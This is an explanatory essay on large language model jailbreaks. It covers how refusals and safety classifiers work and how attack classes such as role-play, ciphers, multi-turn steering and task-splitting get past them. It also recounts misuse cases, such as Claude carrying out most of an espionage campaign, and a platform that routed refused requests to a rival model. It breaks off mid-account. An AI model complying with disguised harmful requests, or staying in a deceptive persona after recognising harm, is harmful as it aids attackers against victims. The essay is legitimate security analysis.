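# Jailbreaks of large language models: how serious a threat they are, and whether safety refusals can be tested exhaustively

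## Refusals, jailbreaks and what a safety test claims

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token, which is usually a word or part of one. Companies like OpenAI and Anthropic offer these models to the public as chatbots and build them into other software, but they forbid some uses, such as getting help with chemical weapons or with breaking into other people's computers. A jailbreak is an input, or a series of inputs, that gets a model to help with a forbidden use. Users began sharing jailbreaks on social media soon after ChatGPT came out. People disagree about how much harm jailbreaks do and whether any amount of testing could show that a system has none left.

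### How a deployed system comes to refuse

A model that has only been pretrained has no particular habit of refusing. In pretraining, developers train the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, and it can then continue a recipe, a legal brief or a burglar's manual. Developers then reward the model for following instructions, using ratings of its answers from people or another AI system, and train it to decline the requests they have ruled out. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) describes the goal as a model that refuses harmful requests and still answers harmless ones.

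That makes refusal a learned tendency. The model doesn't check requests against a list of banned topics, and whether it refuses can depend on small details of the input. For example, chat software puts formatting markers before and after each user message. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, sent the same harmful requests to three small open models with and without the markers that follow the message. Without them, refusals fell from 100 to 85 per cent on one Llama model, from 96 to 59 per cent on a newer Llama, and from 98 to 81 per cent on a Qwen model.

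Refusal training doesn't stop every harmful request, so developers put other programs around the model. One of these is a classifier, a separate model that reads inputs or outputs and blocks those it scores as harmful. The older method is to train a classifier on examples of violations, so a change of policy requires new examples and retraining. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's newer classifiers apply a written policy directly to new content.

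*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how Anthropic's classifiers work. The earlier design had one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. Attackers could get past the first by scattering a harmful request through an innocent-looking context. They could get past the second by having the model answer in substitute words, which looked innocuous because that classifier did not have the prompt. The newer design uses an exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the prompt, in batches of tokens, while the model is still writing.

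Running a good classifier over every conversation takes a lot of compute, so a lighter one screens all the traffic and passes the suspicious share (about a tenth, in one version) to a better one. A false alarm at the first stage only leads to a second check. In the latest version, the first stage is a probe, a small formula applied to numbers that the guarded model has already computed while answering. Someone must also choose the score at which the system blocks. For the exchange classifier, Cunningham and colleagues set it so that the system would refuse 0.1 per cent of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. A stricter setting stops more attacks but also produces more false positives, which are harmless requests that a safeguard blocks, such as questions about chemistry homework.

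"Safeguard" covers everything so far, plus monitoring and account bans. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes using several layers of protection, so that when one fails the others can still prevent the harm or raise an alarm. A tester therefore has to say what was tested, because an attack that defeats the bare model may fail against the product.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injections and the main kinds of attack

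In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, whereas in a prompt injection the user is the victim of someone who hides instructions in material the model reads for the user. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a web page in which the page's owner has hidden an instruction to forward the user's email. To resist a jailbreak, the model has to refuse the user's request, but to resist an injection it has to continue the user's task and ignore the hidden instructions. An attacker can combine the two by hiding a jailbreak in a document, but the disputes here are mostly about users who attack the system themselves.

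Jailbreaks, in the sense used here, work through a model's inputs. Someone who has a copy of a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) can also train the refusals away, as Zhao and colleagues did to open models with 50 to 400 examples. This is a serious problem for openly released models, but it is not a jailbreak.

Hong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, sorted 272 studies of attacks, defences and ways of measuring them. Their long taxonomy of attacks can be summarised in a few broad classes. In role-play, the user asks the model to answer as a character who isn't bound by the usual rules. Disguise puts the request into a cipher, a less common language, computer code or substitute vocabulary that the model can still follow. Gradual steering starts with innocent questions and moves towards the forbidden one over many turns. According to Kumari, in *Explained*, a newspaper guide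 to the subject, Microsoft said that its version, Crescendo, could get past safety filters in fewer than ten exchanges. An attacker can also split a task into parts that each look harmless and have them recombined later. In automated search, a program, often another language model, sends variants of a request, scores the replies and keeps the variants that come closer to working.

Real attacks mix these freely, and for that reason Hong and colleagues let one method carry several labels.

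### Why refusals fail

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) tested attacks on GPT-4 and Claude v1.3. OpenAI and Anthropic have long since replaced those models, so the reported success rates are out of date. The two causes of failure that the paper identified have held up better, and much later work starts from them.

The first is competing objectives. Developers train a single model to continue text plausibly, to do what the user asks and to stay safe. These goals usually agree, but an attacker looks for a prompt on which they conflict, so that refusing would mean disobeying an innocuous instruction or stopping where ordinary text almost never stops. Wei and colleagues tested this by rewording two such attacks to keep their form but remove the conflict. On 32 harmful prompts, the share that got an on-topic answer from GPT-4 fell from 22 to 6 per cent for one attack and from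 25 per cent to zero for the other. They argued that a bigger model would not fix this, because the conflict comes from the training objective. The objective for InstructGPT, an ancestor of GPT-4, includes a penalty for drifting too far from the pretrained model, so its training already balanced safety against other goals.

The second cause is mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers a much wider range of text than safety training, so a model can understand harmful requests in forms that its safety training never covered. For example, GPT-4 could understand requests written in a common text encoding, and it gave on-topic answers to about a third of the harmful ones. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo was safer here because it mostly could not understand the encoded requests.

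The two causes also have a greater effect in combination. Three techniques worked against GPT-4 on 22, 25 and 34 per cent of the prompts when used separately, and on 56 per cent when combined. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests whether techniques that a model resists one at a time succeed when combined.

This is still a hypothesis. Wei and colleagues had no access to the models' weights or training data and called their confirmation indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) says the specific reasons for failure are not sufficiently understood. Researchers can examine open models more directly.

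At each token, the model's internal state is a long list of numbers. Take the average state over many harmful prompts, subtract the average over many harmless ones, and scale the result to length one:

$$v = \frac{\bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \bar h_{\text{harmful}} - \bar h_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}$$

This gives a direction, and how far a new prompt's state points along it roughly measures whatever separates the two sets. Zhao and colleagues found that at the last token of the user's message, this measure tracks whether the request is harmful, while at the end of the formatting markers it tracks whether the model is about to refuse. To show that the two are separate, they asked models whether a given harmless request could cause harm. Pushing the internal state along the harmfulness direction changed the answer from no to yes, but pushing it along the refusal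 direction generally left the answer at no.

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) then measured how successful jailbreaks affect the harmfulness and refusal signals, chiefly in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A role-play attack left the harmfulness signal high but lowered the refusal signal. An attack that disguised requests as code suppressed both, so the prompts looked much like harmless ones. These results may correspond to Wei's two causes, with something else overriding refusal in the first case and the model never detecting a reason to refuse in the second, but the study did not test this. A third attack, in which a program repeatedly rewords the request, fits less well. It lowered the harmfulness signal while the refusal signal stayed active, and the model still answered, so a refusal signal in the prompt isn't enough to produce a refusal.

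Chua and colleagues also measured both signals over the first 32 tokens of the answer. The signals returned strongly for the role-play and rewording attacks but only weakly for the code disguise. By then the model was already answering, which is a reasonable argument for safeguards that monitor the answer as well as the prompt. They saw similar patterns in a Qwen model, but these are small open models, and the largest commercial ones may behave differently.

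Kumar and Ahuja doubt that one explanation covers every jailbreak, and they explain each one separately. For each successful attack, they searched for a small set of internal edits that would restore the refusal. On a Llama model, about six edits were enough on average, judging by the first token of the reply, which is a simple proxy for a full refusal. If different attacks do disturb different things inside the model, a tester can't establish that it is safe by taking one internal measurement, and has to send it inputs and check the replies.

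### What a test can claim

Call the set of all inputs an attacker could send the attack space, $X$. It includes long conversations, files and images as well as single questions. A safety test might support either of two claims about it:

$$\text{A jailbreak exists:}\quad \exists\, x \in X \text{ such that } x \text{ gets the forbidden result}$$

$$\text{No jailbreak exists:}\quad \forall\, x \in X,\; x \text{ does not get the forbidden result}$$

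The first needs only one example, but the second is about every member of $X$, which is far too large to test exhaustively.

In a hypothetical case, a developer forbids its assistant to explain how to open the lock on somebody else's bicycle. A tester asks a thousand times, politely and rudely, in Portuguese, in verse, and posing as a worried parent or a locksmith's apprentice. The assistant refuses every time. Then a second tester has a long chat with it about bicycle maintenance, and in the fortieth message the assistant explains how to open the lock. This proves the first claim, that a jailbreak exists, regardless of the thousand refusals. Without the second tester, the record would show only refusals, even though the same jailbreak would have worked for the next person who tried it.

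Something close to this happened in Wei and colleagues' tests. One popular role-play attack worked against GPT-4 on three quarters of the 32 prompts. Against Claude v1.3 it worked on none, and on 317 further prompts its success rate rounded to zero. Anyone who tested only that attack on Claude would have recorded several hundred refusals. Yet for each of the 32 prompts, at least one of the 28 attacks they tried got Claude to answer. In a more recent case, reported by Cunningham and colleagues, participants in a paid bounty programme sent 569,000 queries to one version of Anthropic's system without finding a single jailbreak that drew fully detailed answers to all eight target questions. Experts working outside the programme then found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and considerable effort.

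Even for a single prompt, it can be hard to establish by testing whether a model will refuse. Models usually pick each token partly at random, so the same prompt may get different responses on different tries. Kumari cites Microsoft's warning that a prompt that fails once may succeed if modified or repeated. Wei and colleagues minimized this randomness in their main runs, which makes results easier to compare but leaves out some of the responses an attacker would see.

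Showing that a jailbreak works also takes some care, because somebody has to decide what counts as the forbidden result. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer, regardless of quality. Cunningham and colleagues required answers at least half as detailed, on a scoring rubric, as those of a model without safeguards. The same reply could count as a jailbreak under the first rule and a failed attempt under the second. Hong and colleagues found that automated graders can give different verdicts on identical outputs when the description of the forbidden behaviour changes. They also found that a low attack success rate sometimes means only that the model was unable to handle a disguised request properly. A safety test that counts those failures as refusals is partly measuring a lack of ability, which the next model may not share.

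The existence claim is also weak. It doesn't establish how long a thief would need to find an input that gets the model to explain how to open the bicycle lock, or whether the thief could have learned as much from a video. Whether jailbreaks give real attackers something they could not easily get elsewhere is a separate question from whether any finite number of trials can show that a system resists them. A person can hold that jailbreaks are dangerous and that good testing can keep them in check, or that no test will ever rule them out and that this hardly matters, or any other combination.

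## The case that jailbreaks are a practical threat

Years before ChatGPT, researchers found that they could fool image classifiers, the programs that label what is in a picture. Changing a photograph's pixels, often too slightly for a person to notice, could make a program mistake one object for another. The researchers called such pictures adversarial examples and often presented the work as security research. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) objected that real attackers usually had easier methods, such as covering a stop sign to make a driverless car miss it. They asked anyone who studied adversarial examples as a security problem to give at least one convincing example of a real system and an attacker with a reason to use the method.

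Jailbreaks could be a practical threat for four reasons. They work on products the public already uses, they require only text, and anyone who finds one can reuse and share it. They may also give the attacker something useful. This last reason is the hardest to check, because a jailbreak can have the other three properties and still do little harm if it only produces information that a search engine would have found.

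Recorded misuse can test these conditions, but a case is evidence about jailbreaks only if the attacker got past a safeguard that would have blocked the request. If a criminal simply asks a model for help and gets it, either the safeguards had a gap or the developer chose to allow that kind of request.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

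The operators used Claude Code, a version of Anthropic's Claude model that can run commands on a computer. A person chose each target, and the group's own software then broke the attack into small technical jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to help with attacks, but each job looked harmless by itself, and the operators claimed to work for legitimate security firms doing defensive testing.

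Claude mapped the victims' networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. People stepped in mainly to approve the next stage. In one part of an attack, Claude worked for one to four hours and the operator for two to ten minutes. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work.

This is good evidence that a bypass can work on a live product for long enough to matter, but weaker evidence of how much the group gained. Claude sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery, so the operators had to check its results. They relied mostly on open-source hacking tools, and Anthropic does not estimate how many of the break-ins the well-funded group would have managed without Claude.

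The account also comes from Anthropic itself. It leaves out the victims' names and the text of the prompts, and the company can see only what passed through Claude. Anthropic is unlikely to have invented the story outright, because publishing it meant admitting an embarrassing failure, but a dramatic account of what Claude can do can also help its business.

### Other attackers who got past refusals

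A breach of Mexican government systems has better outside support. The account in the Los Angeles Times' *How our AI bots are ignoring their programming and giving hackers superpowers* (2026) comes from Gambit Security, the Israeli firm that discovered the breach. Claude refused at first, but the hackers eventually got its help after sending more than 1,000 prompts and claiming that they had permission to test the systems. They took 150 gigabytes of data from nine government systems, including tax records and property details, with 195 million identities in all. Although a thousand prompts is tedious for one person to send, the effort is small compared with the value of a country's tax records.

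Anthropic confirmed that it had banned the accounts. ChatGPT's role is less clear. Gambit found that the hackers turned to it for data analysis and for advice on moving through the systems undetected, while OpenAI told the Los Angeles Times that its models had refused the attempts it identified. Both could be true if some of the questions looked like ordinary data analysis and OpenAI never identified them as part of the attack.

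A Russian-speaking criminal known as bandcampro also posed as an authorised security tester, this time to Google's Gemini, and the claim carried over from one session to the next. The criminal ran a Telegram channel for American conspiracy theorists and used Gemini to write its posts and manage servers, according to 24tv.ua's *Российский хакер взломал Google Gemini, чтобы ограбить криптокошельки*, which relays findings from security researchers at TrendAI Research. Gemini also produced likely variants of stolen passwords, which opened the administration panels of 29 websites. At least one victim lost the contents of more than 40 cryptocurrency wallets.

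It is hard to tell how much of this depended on the jailbreak. A short program can generate password variants, and the wallet thefts relied on a fake installer that gave the criminal control of the victim's computer. The researchers considered the labour saved more important, because one low-skilled person did work that used to take a team.

Other attackers hid their purpose by splitting up the work. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an Iranian user who built spying software and phishing pages aimed at people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests, but the safeguards were less effective when the user broke the work into pieces that looked like ordinary web development. The user built and tested the tools with Claude but did not run live operations through it. Anthropic gives no count of victims.

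A cell in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for a rocket. Anthropic blocked many of its requests, but the cell concealed what the software was for and spread the work over separate sessions. When a test firing failed, the cell returned within hours and used Claude to work out why. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the cell had built simulation tools that run without Claude.

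Sometimes users got past a refusal by asking again. Claude refused when a user linked to the Chinese police asked for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing unrest and dissent. After further prompting, it wrote guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for measures such as coercive interviews and close monitoring. Anthropic doesn't say whether the police acted on it. The company is the only source for the Iranian, Yemeni and Chinese cases.

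### Misuse that needed no jailbreak

Many of the cases that Anthropic describes involve no refusal. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps, which exchanged messages with at least 25,000 users over two weeks in April 2026. The studio's instructions looked like those of an ordinary role-playing service. Claude stayed in character in practically every exchange that Anthropic sampled, including a few in which its reasoning had identified the harm. The studio had no refusal to overcome, although it did hide its purpose, which makes this case somewhat similar to the espionage case.

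In the biology cases, even a model that nobody could jailbreak would have given the same help. A customer of an unauthorised reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application on poxviruses in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the project was about weakening the virus, although the same knowledge could help someone strengthen it. Two other researchers redesigned venoms and toxins with little interference. Anthropic says this was by design, because it built the classifier to keep novices from making known weapons. The researchers did evade Anthropic's ban on users in certain countries, but they used disguised accounts and connections rather than a jailbreak.

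Anthropic doesn't say whether Claude refused any of the work in three Russian cases, so it is impossible to tell whether they involved jailbreaks. The first is a group of Russian-speaking spies that Anthropic links to Midnight Blizzard, a hacking group known from earlier public reporting. The spies targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and used AI to rebuild their malicious software whenever a security product detected it. They also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. The other two cases are an extortionist who moved from hotel-booking systems to AI companies and a team that was building a swarm of attack drones.

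Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) also describes a large extortion operation, a North Korean scheme to get jobs by fraud, and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold AI-generated ransomware. These cases are evidence that criminals find the models useful, which supports one of the four conditions, that the models have capabilities worth jailbreaking them for. They don't show how often the models would have refused without a jailbreak.

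### Reuse and sale

The attackers used commercial products and needed only text to bypass the safeguards. The crimes also required servers, stolen passwords and often stolen API keys, which let software use a model at someone else's expense.

The best evidence that attackers reuse successful techniques comes from an AI laboratory that was trying to copy Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic hides so that competitors can't train their own models on it. The laboratory sent more than 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique. Most failed, but Anthropic found that the laboratory used the ones that worked in a larger campaign. A low attack success rate can therefore understate the threat, because an attacker can discard the techniques that fail and keep using one that works until somebody fixes the flaw.

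Jailbreaks also spread from one person to another. Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, reports research by the security team Cato CTRL on Trim, a Russian-speaking criminal. Within three months, Trim went from posting a jailbreak tutorial on a forum to selling a hacking tool built on jailbroken Claude models. A grey-market key to Claude cost $4. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak models for help with weapons and planning attacks.

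Counting forum advertisements would overstate the number of working jailbreaks, because sellers do not always have what they advertise. Darknet sellers offer special AI for hacking, but experts cited in Vedomosti's *В даркнете начали продавать нейросети под видом специального ИИ для взломов* (2026) say the buyers are overpaying for ordinary, safe models. One group that Anthropic tracked sold cheap access to Claude, but secretly sent customers' requests to a different model and stole the customers' login details.

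### Why rising capability raises the stakes

Suppose that attackers make $N$ attempts, that a share $p$ of them get past the safeguards, and that each success does harm $h$ on average. The expected harm is

$$H = N \times p \times h$$

If developers halve the bypass rate $p$ while better models triple the harm per bypass $h$, the overall harm still rises by half. A bypass rate that was tolerable when the model could only write a clumsy phishing email may be too high once it can carry out an entire cyberattack.

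Plenty of evidence shows that models are getting better at the relevant work. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), measures cyber tasks by how long they would take a human expert. The length of task that models could complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every eight months. In biology, AISI asked people without expertise to write a laboratory plan for recovering a virus. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible plan as those with only the internet. The report includes models released up to October 2025, so it doesn't cover the strongest current ones. When Anthropic announced the espionage case, it gave a shorter doubling time of six months for cyber capabilities.

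Success in a test doesn't translate directly into harm. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk based on the threat the attacker posed, the model's contribution and the observed or possible damage. The share at medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second.

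Guru and colleagues acknowledge that some of this rise may come from better detection. They also chose accounts whose activity they could describe in detail, and these may not be typical. The score measures how worrying a case is, so an attacker can score highly without breaking into anything. Still, more of the accounts asked for help with work that only makes sense inside a victim's network, such as finding user accounts and extracting data automatically. One would expect this if attackers were giving models more of the operation.

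A better objection to the formula is that $p$ varies between models, and developers can put their strictest safeguards on the most capable ones. In the cases Anthropic published in September 2026, the only misuse it found of its most powerful models, Claude Fable and Mythos, was one attempt to copy a model's abilities. In another case, a researcher was planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals. Classifiers blocked this work on the stronger models, so the researcher spent weeks using two of the weakest, and Anthropic judged their help to be mainly clerical. Where stricter safeguards on stronger models work, the harm from successful jailbreaks grows more slowly than the best model's abilities.

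It works only while the safeguards on the best models hold. AISI found vulnerabilities in every system it tested, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to a recent universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship. They also mention an alleged jailbreak that led the US government to shut down access to Claude Fable 5. When a universal jailbreak spreads, $p$ rises at once for everyone who has it, on the model where $h$ is largest.

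### Trying the next model

An attacker whom one model refuses can go to another. If model $i$ complies with probability $p_i$, and the models' responses are independent, the chance that at least one of $k$ models complies is

$$P = 1 - \prod_{i=1}^{k}(1 - p_i)$$

An attacker who tries five models that each refuse nine times out of ten will succeed with at least one of them 41 per cent of the time, if their refusals are independent. The real figure would probably be lower, because a request that one developer's model refuses is likely to be refused by the others too. But a sensible attacker will soon learn which model is the most permissive.

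At least one business automated this. In May 2026 Anthropic's classifier blocked a grant application for research that would make the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Anthropic traced it to a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Claude isn't available. The platform's developer had built a fallback that sent a competitor's model the requests Claude would refuse. A later version included a software test that failed if one of those requests reached Claude. Claude had written much of the code, which the developer had described as a fix for excessive refusals.

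The classifier worked and Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days and the research continued. Trim's hacking tool also came with a list of other models to use when Claude refused, according to Mascellino. If attackers switch models this easily, a developer that makes its model very hard to jailbreak protects the public only to the extent that its competitors do the same.

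Permissive models weaken the case that jailbreaks are a practical threat, because an attacker who can get the same help from one doesn't need to jailbreak a strict model. *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude jailbreaks* (Markovic, 2026) describes Luciferus, a subscription service that the security company Sophos found on a hacking forum. Luciferus can generate malicious software and has no refusals for customers to get past. A jailbreak of a leading model adds to the danger only when that model can do something useful that Luciferus and similar services can't.

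### Gaps in the record

Nobody has published a count of failed attempts, so there is no way to calculate $p$ for real attackers. The Iranian user's nine refusals out of ten and the laboratory's 12,000 test requests are rare evidence of it, but each comes from a single actor. Anthropic says the cases it publishes aren't typical misuse, and it can describe only the people it caught. That leaves out people who gave up after the first refusal and people who succeeded unnoticed, so the published cases could make jailbreaks look either more or less effective than they are.

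Barton-Cooper and Gleave blame how companies handle reports. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers and has studied what jailbreaks cost to find. Many developers have no official channel for reporting a jailbreak. Those that pay for reports usually require confidentiality and grade the severity themselves by unpublished rules. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that it had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Researchers found these jailbreaks, so they don't show what criminals are doing, but the same secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to learn how many usable ones exist.

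Independent confirmation is also scarce. Outside firms investigated the Mexican breach, bandcampro and Trim, but they sell protection against such attacks, which gives them a reason to make the attacks sound alarming. In most of the other cases, only the developer has the conversations, and it has published summaries of them.

No known mass-casualty attack has depended on a jailbreak. The reports about Boko Haram concern training and intentions, and Anthropic says that its biology cases are not evidence of an imminent threat that Claude is making worse. This record is less reassuring if models have only recently become able to help with such an attack. Anthropic judged that its 2025 models, such as Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4.5, were well below the level at which they could meaningfully assist a skilled person with dangerous biological research, but it says it can no longer give that assurance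 for its current models. If Anthropic is right, jailbreaks could have provided little help of this kind during most of the years without an attack.

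## The case that most jailbreaks give attackers little

Sceptics doubt that jailbreaks give criminals much that they could not have got anyway. For example, a thief who could have learned to open a bicycle lock from a free video gains almost nothing from a jailbroken chatbot. Sceptics can hold this view and still accept nearly everything in the record of misuse. Criminals do jailbreak commercial models, and developers will probably never find every flaw first.

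### Capability gain

Capability gain is what a jailbreak lets an attacker do beyond what other available tools already allow. Suppose that $A_J$ is how well an attacker can do some harmful task with the jailbroken model, and that $A_1, \dots, A_n$ are how well they could do it with each alternative, such as a search engine, a textbook, a weaker model or ordinary hacking software. The gain is then

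$$G = \max\bigl(0,\; A_J - \max(A_1, \dots, A_n)\bigr)$$

A jailbreak helps an attacker only as far as it improves on their best alternative. Jailbreaking even the strongest model therefore gives them nothing on a task that a search engine handles just as well, though the same jailbreak may help them a lot on another task.

Sceptics most often mention open-weight models, whose weights anybody can download, as the alternative to jailbreaking. Van hamme, in *Jailbreaking*, a post for the security company Blue41, argues that attackers use the easiest method available, which is seldom a clever prompt. A prompt that gets past a commercial model's refusals stops working when the company fixes the flaw, and the attacker has to start again. Somebody who downloads an open-weight model can permanently remove its refusals by changing its internals. Many people don't need to, because others have already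 posted copies with the refusals removed. Attackers who use these models also avoid company classifiers and account bans.

Van hamme also argues that a successful jailbreak gives an attacker little information that search engines, textbooks and online communities don't already offer. He concludes that companies are largely right not to care much about jailbreaks, but expects this to change as models gain more autonomy. The post has no date, but the newest work it cites is from 2024, before the espionage campaign and the other cases in which a model did much of the attacker's work.

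Those cases fit poorly with the claim that attackers take the path of least resistance. The hackers in the Mexican case and the cell in Yemen both persisted with Claude after it refused or Anthropic blocked them, even though free models with no refusals were available to them. They may have stayed with Claude out of habit, or because a large open model needs expensive hardware, but the simplest explanation is that Claude was better at the work.

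The argument that attackers could use open models instead is strongest for tasks those models already do well. For harder tasks, the gain from jailbreaking a leading model lasts until an open model catches up. A sceptic can accept this and say that safeguards on leading models only delay attackers. How much the delay helps depends on what defenders do with it, such as whether they use the same models to fix their software first.

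### What the model can't know

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a more general argument in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024). They say that whether an output is harmful usually depends on who asked for it and what they do with it, and that the model often has no information about either. In their example, an email asking an employee to review an attached invoice is either harmless or a phishing attempt, depending on the attachment, which the model is never given. A model has to write such emails to be useful in an office, so it will sometimes help a criminal.

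On this view, developers are mistaken to seek safety by trying to train a model that nobody can misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most of the defences outside the model. Against phishing, those defences are the email provider's filters and the browser's warnings, which work equally well whether a person or a machine wrote the message. They also want anyone who reports a danger to compare it with what people could already do without the model.

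Recorded cases give this argument some support. In the 2025 espionage campaign, Claude had no way to check the operators' story that they worked for security firms. A model trained to refuse more firmly would have turned away real security testers who made the same requests. Anthropic caught the group by looking at activity across accounts, the kind of defence Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

The argument that most jailbreaks give attackers little is weaker where the information is dangerous in almost anyone's hands. Few people have an innocent need for complete instructions for a chemical weapon, so refusing affects few legitimate users, and nothing like a spam filter exists to catch the misuse. The argument also applies better to models that write text than to models that act. A model running commands on a stranger's network can sometimes detect that the network belongs to a hospital, though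 it still can't determine whether the hospital hired the person giving the orders.

### Answers that get worse under a jailbreak

The formula for capability gain uses the ability of the *jailbroken* model, which may be lower than the model's normal ability. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) took up this problem in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* after they tried to reproduce a published claim that GPT-4 would answer many forbidden requests if the user translated them into Scots Gaelic. GPT-4 did stop refusing, but its instructions were too vague and muddled to be useful, so they called this kind of jailbreak "empty".

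Many earlier studies had counted such answers as successes, because their graders checked mainly whether the model had refused. Souly and colleagues built a grader that also scores how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5:

$$\text{score} = (1 - \text{refused}) \times \frac{\text{specific} + \text{convincing} - 2}{8}$$

The grader gives a 0 to refusals and to answers that comply but are as vague and implausible as possible. Only a detailed and convincing answer gets a 1. With this grader, most of the 37 jailbreaks tested were much less effective than their inventors had reported.

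They then checked whether the jailbreaks were making the answers worse. One test used Dolphin, an open model trained not to refuse, so any fall in its score under a jailbreak must come from damage to the answer. In another test, they put ordinary exam questions to GPT-4o in jailbreak form. In both tests, the jailbreaks that were better at getting past refusals tended to do more damage. This makes sense for disguises, since a model that has to decode a cipher or write in a language it knows poorly has less ability left for the task. The models are old now, and a stronger model may handle the same disguise without difficulty.

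It is hard to say exactly how good a set of bomb instructions is without building the bomb. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, found a way round this. They made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as school mathematics problems, then jailbroke them and marked the results. The jailbreak tax is the share of the original accuracy that disappears:

$$T = \frac{\text{accuracy without refusals or jailbreak} - \text{accuracy under jailbreak}}{\text{accuracy without refusals or jailbreak}}$$

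Across eight kinds of jailbreak and five sets of questions, the tax, or loss of accuracy, reached 92 per cent in the worst case. That attack nearly always got the model to answer a mathematics problem, but the answer was nearly always wrong. Larger models were also affected. The tax varied widely between attacks with similar success rates, though, and some attacks barely reduced the model's accuracy.

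A moderate tax can cancel the gain. If a model does 90 per cent of a set of tasks correctly and an open model without refusals does 65 per cent, a jailbreak with a 30 per cent tax brings the stronger model down to 63 per cent, and the attacker would do better with the open one. With a 10 per cent tax, the jailbroken model gets 81 per cent, 16 points more than the open model.

A skilled attacker will look for the second kind of jailbreak, so the average jailbreak tax is a poor guide to the most serious threats. Splitting a job into innocent-looking parts probably reduces accuracy very little, because each part reaches the model in plain language. The strongest results against Anthropic's classifiers are also evidence against the idea that jailbreaks generally give attackers little, because Cunningham and colleagues counted only detailed answers and experts still found universal jailbreaks.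 The studies of answer quality are a good reason to distrust a high attack success rate when the graders only looked for refusals, but they give little reason to dismiss a jailbreak whose answers somebody has checked.

### Novices in a laboratory

An accurate answer may not help someone who lacks the skill to use it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Over the summer of 2025, the participants worked on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the internet and AI models, and the other half could use only the internet.

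In the group with AI, 5.2 per cent (about four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent (about five people) in the group without it. A difference of about one person is too small to show that the models made participants worse at the tasks.

The numbers are also too low to rule out a substantial benefit from AI. By a rough calculation, a trial of this size would miss a doubling of the success rate from 6.6 per cent about seven times in ten. Unlike the overall result, the results for single tasks slightly favour AI. The AI group did better on four of the five, and on growing cells, 69 per cent succeeded compared with 55 per cent. When Hong, Kleinman and colleagues pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical one by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74, which would be a hindrance, to 2.62.

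This is still the sceptics' best evidence in biology, because it measures what people did in a laboratory, whereas AISI asked its novices only for a written plan. Laboratory work also involves keeping cells alive and noticing when a sample is contaminated, and an AI model that explains the procedure well may not help much with that.

The trial measured the effect of help from models, not the effect of jailbreaks, so its evidence about jailbreaks is indirect. If a model's help makes little difference to a novice, then getting that help through a jailbreak makes little difference either. This inference holds only for novices and for models from mid-2025. Anthropic no longer gives the same assurance about its current models that it gave about its 2025 models, and nobody has repeated the laboratory trial with models from 2026.

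### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic publicly disagreed about how much a particular jailbreak would help an attacker. On 9 June Anthropic had released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. Fable 5 went to the public, with safeguards meant to keep users away from the model's most dangerous hacking abilities.

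Two days later, on a Thursday evening, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had found a way past Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies also called officials that night or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so a false alarm would have cost it money.

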